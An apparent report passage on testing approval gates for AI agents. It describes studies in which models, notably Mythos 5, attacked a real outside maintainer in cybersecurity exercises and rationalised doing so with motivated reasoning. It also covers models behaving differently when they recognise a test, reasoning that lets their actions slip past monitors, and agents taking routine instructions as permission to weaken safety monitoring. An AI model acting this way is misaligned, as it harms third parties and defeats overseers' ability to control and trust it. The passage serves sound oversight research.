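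The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model about the situation. With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with the same information, it attacked. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

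Asking an agent about the rules therefore doesn't establish that it will respect an approval gate. KLM's pilots likewise said they planned to use a technique, but few of them used it in flight.

### How far the replays can be trusted

The replays were also rehearsals, so a model that had detected the simulator would have been right to doubt that anyone was in danger, regardless of the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. Detection is a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5's behavior, because its answers to direct questions did change as the evidence accumulated.

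The point at which the replays started may matter more, because Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and was about to submit the code. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack had begun. The same 16 statements might have had more effect several hours earlier. An approval gate that covers the plan as well as each command would let a person see the target before the agent starts work on it.

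Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that a properly designed exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. That assumes the exercise required the attack. In 12% of answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026.

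Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. But the maintainer was real, so arguments for that fact were more likely to be valid than arguments against it, which weakens the pattern as evidence of motivated reasoning. A fairer test would include an exercise with a simulated maintainer and count how often the model wrongly called that person real.

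Other results support their interpretation better. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence didn't justify the change. Anthropic found a similar tendency in a September 2026 review of other incidents. In those incidents, Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

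This is another reason to distrust the 2025 comparison. Harmful behaviour accompanied statements that the situation was real in that experiment, but a statement that the target was fake in the AISI incident. If what a model writes about its situation depends partly on what it is already doing, neither association shows how it would behave if it had identified the situation correctly.

Bad reasoning also makes a reviewer's job harder. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A person who relies on the agent's explanation of a request could be misled the same way. Tests that use planted commands, like Anthropic's test of permission prompts, won't measure this unless the commands come with the kind of explanation a mistaken agent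 would give.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts to solve it. AISI recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
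|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A score of zero may not mean much. Of the two models that scored zero, Opus 5.5 mainly cited the limits of the task or the harm, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited difficulties in carrying out the attack. If GPT-5.5's explanation is accurate, the model might fail to ask for approval with better tools or an easier target. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

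The simulation would also have been a poor forecast of how often Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in the original evaluation. It took some unsanctioned action in 21% of the original runs (with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%), but attempted the most serious kind in 60% of the simulated runs. This may be partly because AISI started every simulated run with a summary of failed attempts, a condition that contributed to the incident but may not have arisen in every original run.

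Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation.

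As a rough calculation, suppose that a newer model attacked in 60% of the runs it didn't recognise as tests, the same rate as Mythos 5, and in none of the runs it did recognise. If it recognised half of the tests, its attack rate would still be 30%. It would have to recognise about 98% of them to match the 1% recorded for Opus 5.

That condition is demanding, which is some reason to think that training helped. It could still be met, though, because a model may identify a test without writing that it has. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, though the question may have prompted the idea. Both explanations could be partly true.

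AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model overreached more often than earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. AISI still treats the behaviour as a failure because the attacks were outside the task even within the simulation.

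Anthropic's latest system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, suggests that models are still becoming more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines this card, which covers Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for awareness that the model never put into words. In 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

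These percentages don't show that the model behaved better than usual in 43% of audits, since the choice could have been minor or worse than usual. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a company can't correct its rehearsal results for awareness, even if it knows how common awareness is.

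Models also sometimes treat real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September 2026 system card in which OpenAI reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. At that rate, an organisation that gives its agents 10,000 tasks would expect about 76 in which an agent seems to treat real files or people as simulated. They therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model said it was in a simulation.

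More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported tests that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data, though it still listed evaluation awareness as a limitation. Blind tests of people must also be kept realistic, but an analyst who recognises one planted sample does not pass that ability on to every other analyst, whereas all copies of a new model share whatever it has learned about tests.

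### Requests that the agent never makes

For an organisation that rehearses an approval gate, all this concerns a step that comes before the reviewer's decision:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share the agent brings to the gate × catch rate.

Planted requests measure only the catch rate, because whoever plants a request makes sure it reaches the reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of planted requests but the agent asks before only half of its dangerous actions, the gate stops 40% of those actions. Better training for the reviewers could raise that to at most 50%.

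An agent may fail to ask for approval because it has lost the instruction to ask, as Yue's did, or because it has misread what it is allowed to do. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases of such misreading in October 2026, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Software that blocks an action until someone approves it removes the agent's discretion only for the actions and routes it covers. To test the rest, an organisation has to rehearse with the agent it will use, on a task as long and as large as the real ones, with an obstacle the agent could get past by exceeding its authority. If the agent acts without asking, that fault needs fixing, even if the agent wrote that it was being tested. A rehearsal in which it asks every time is less informative, because it may have recognised the exercise.

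Records of ordinary work can help, because the agent has no test to recognise. A company can sample completed actions that needed approval under its rules and count how many have an approval on file. Most of these actions will be harmless, so even a small sample will include plenty of harmless ones. Agents might still ask less often before dangerous actions, particularly after several failed attempts at a task, so the company should check long and difficult sessions separately. The records must also come from the computer that carried out the actions, because an agent that forgot to ask may not mention this in its own summary.
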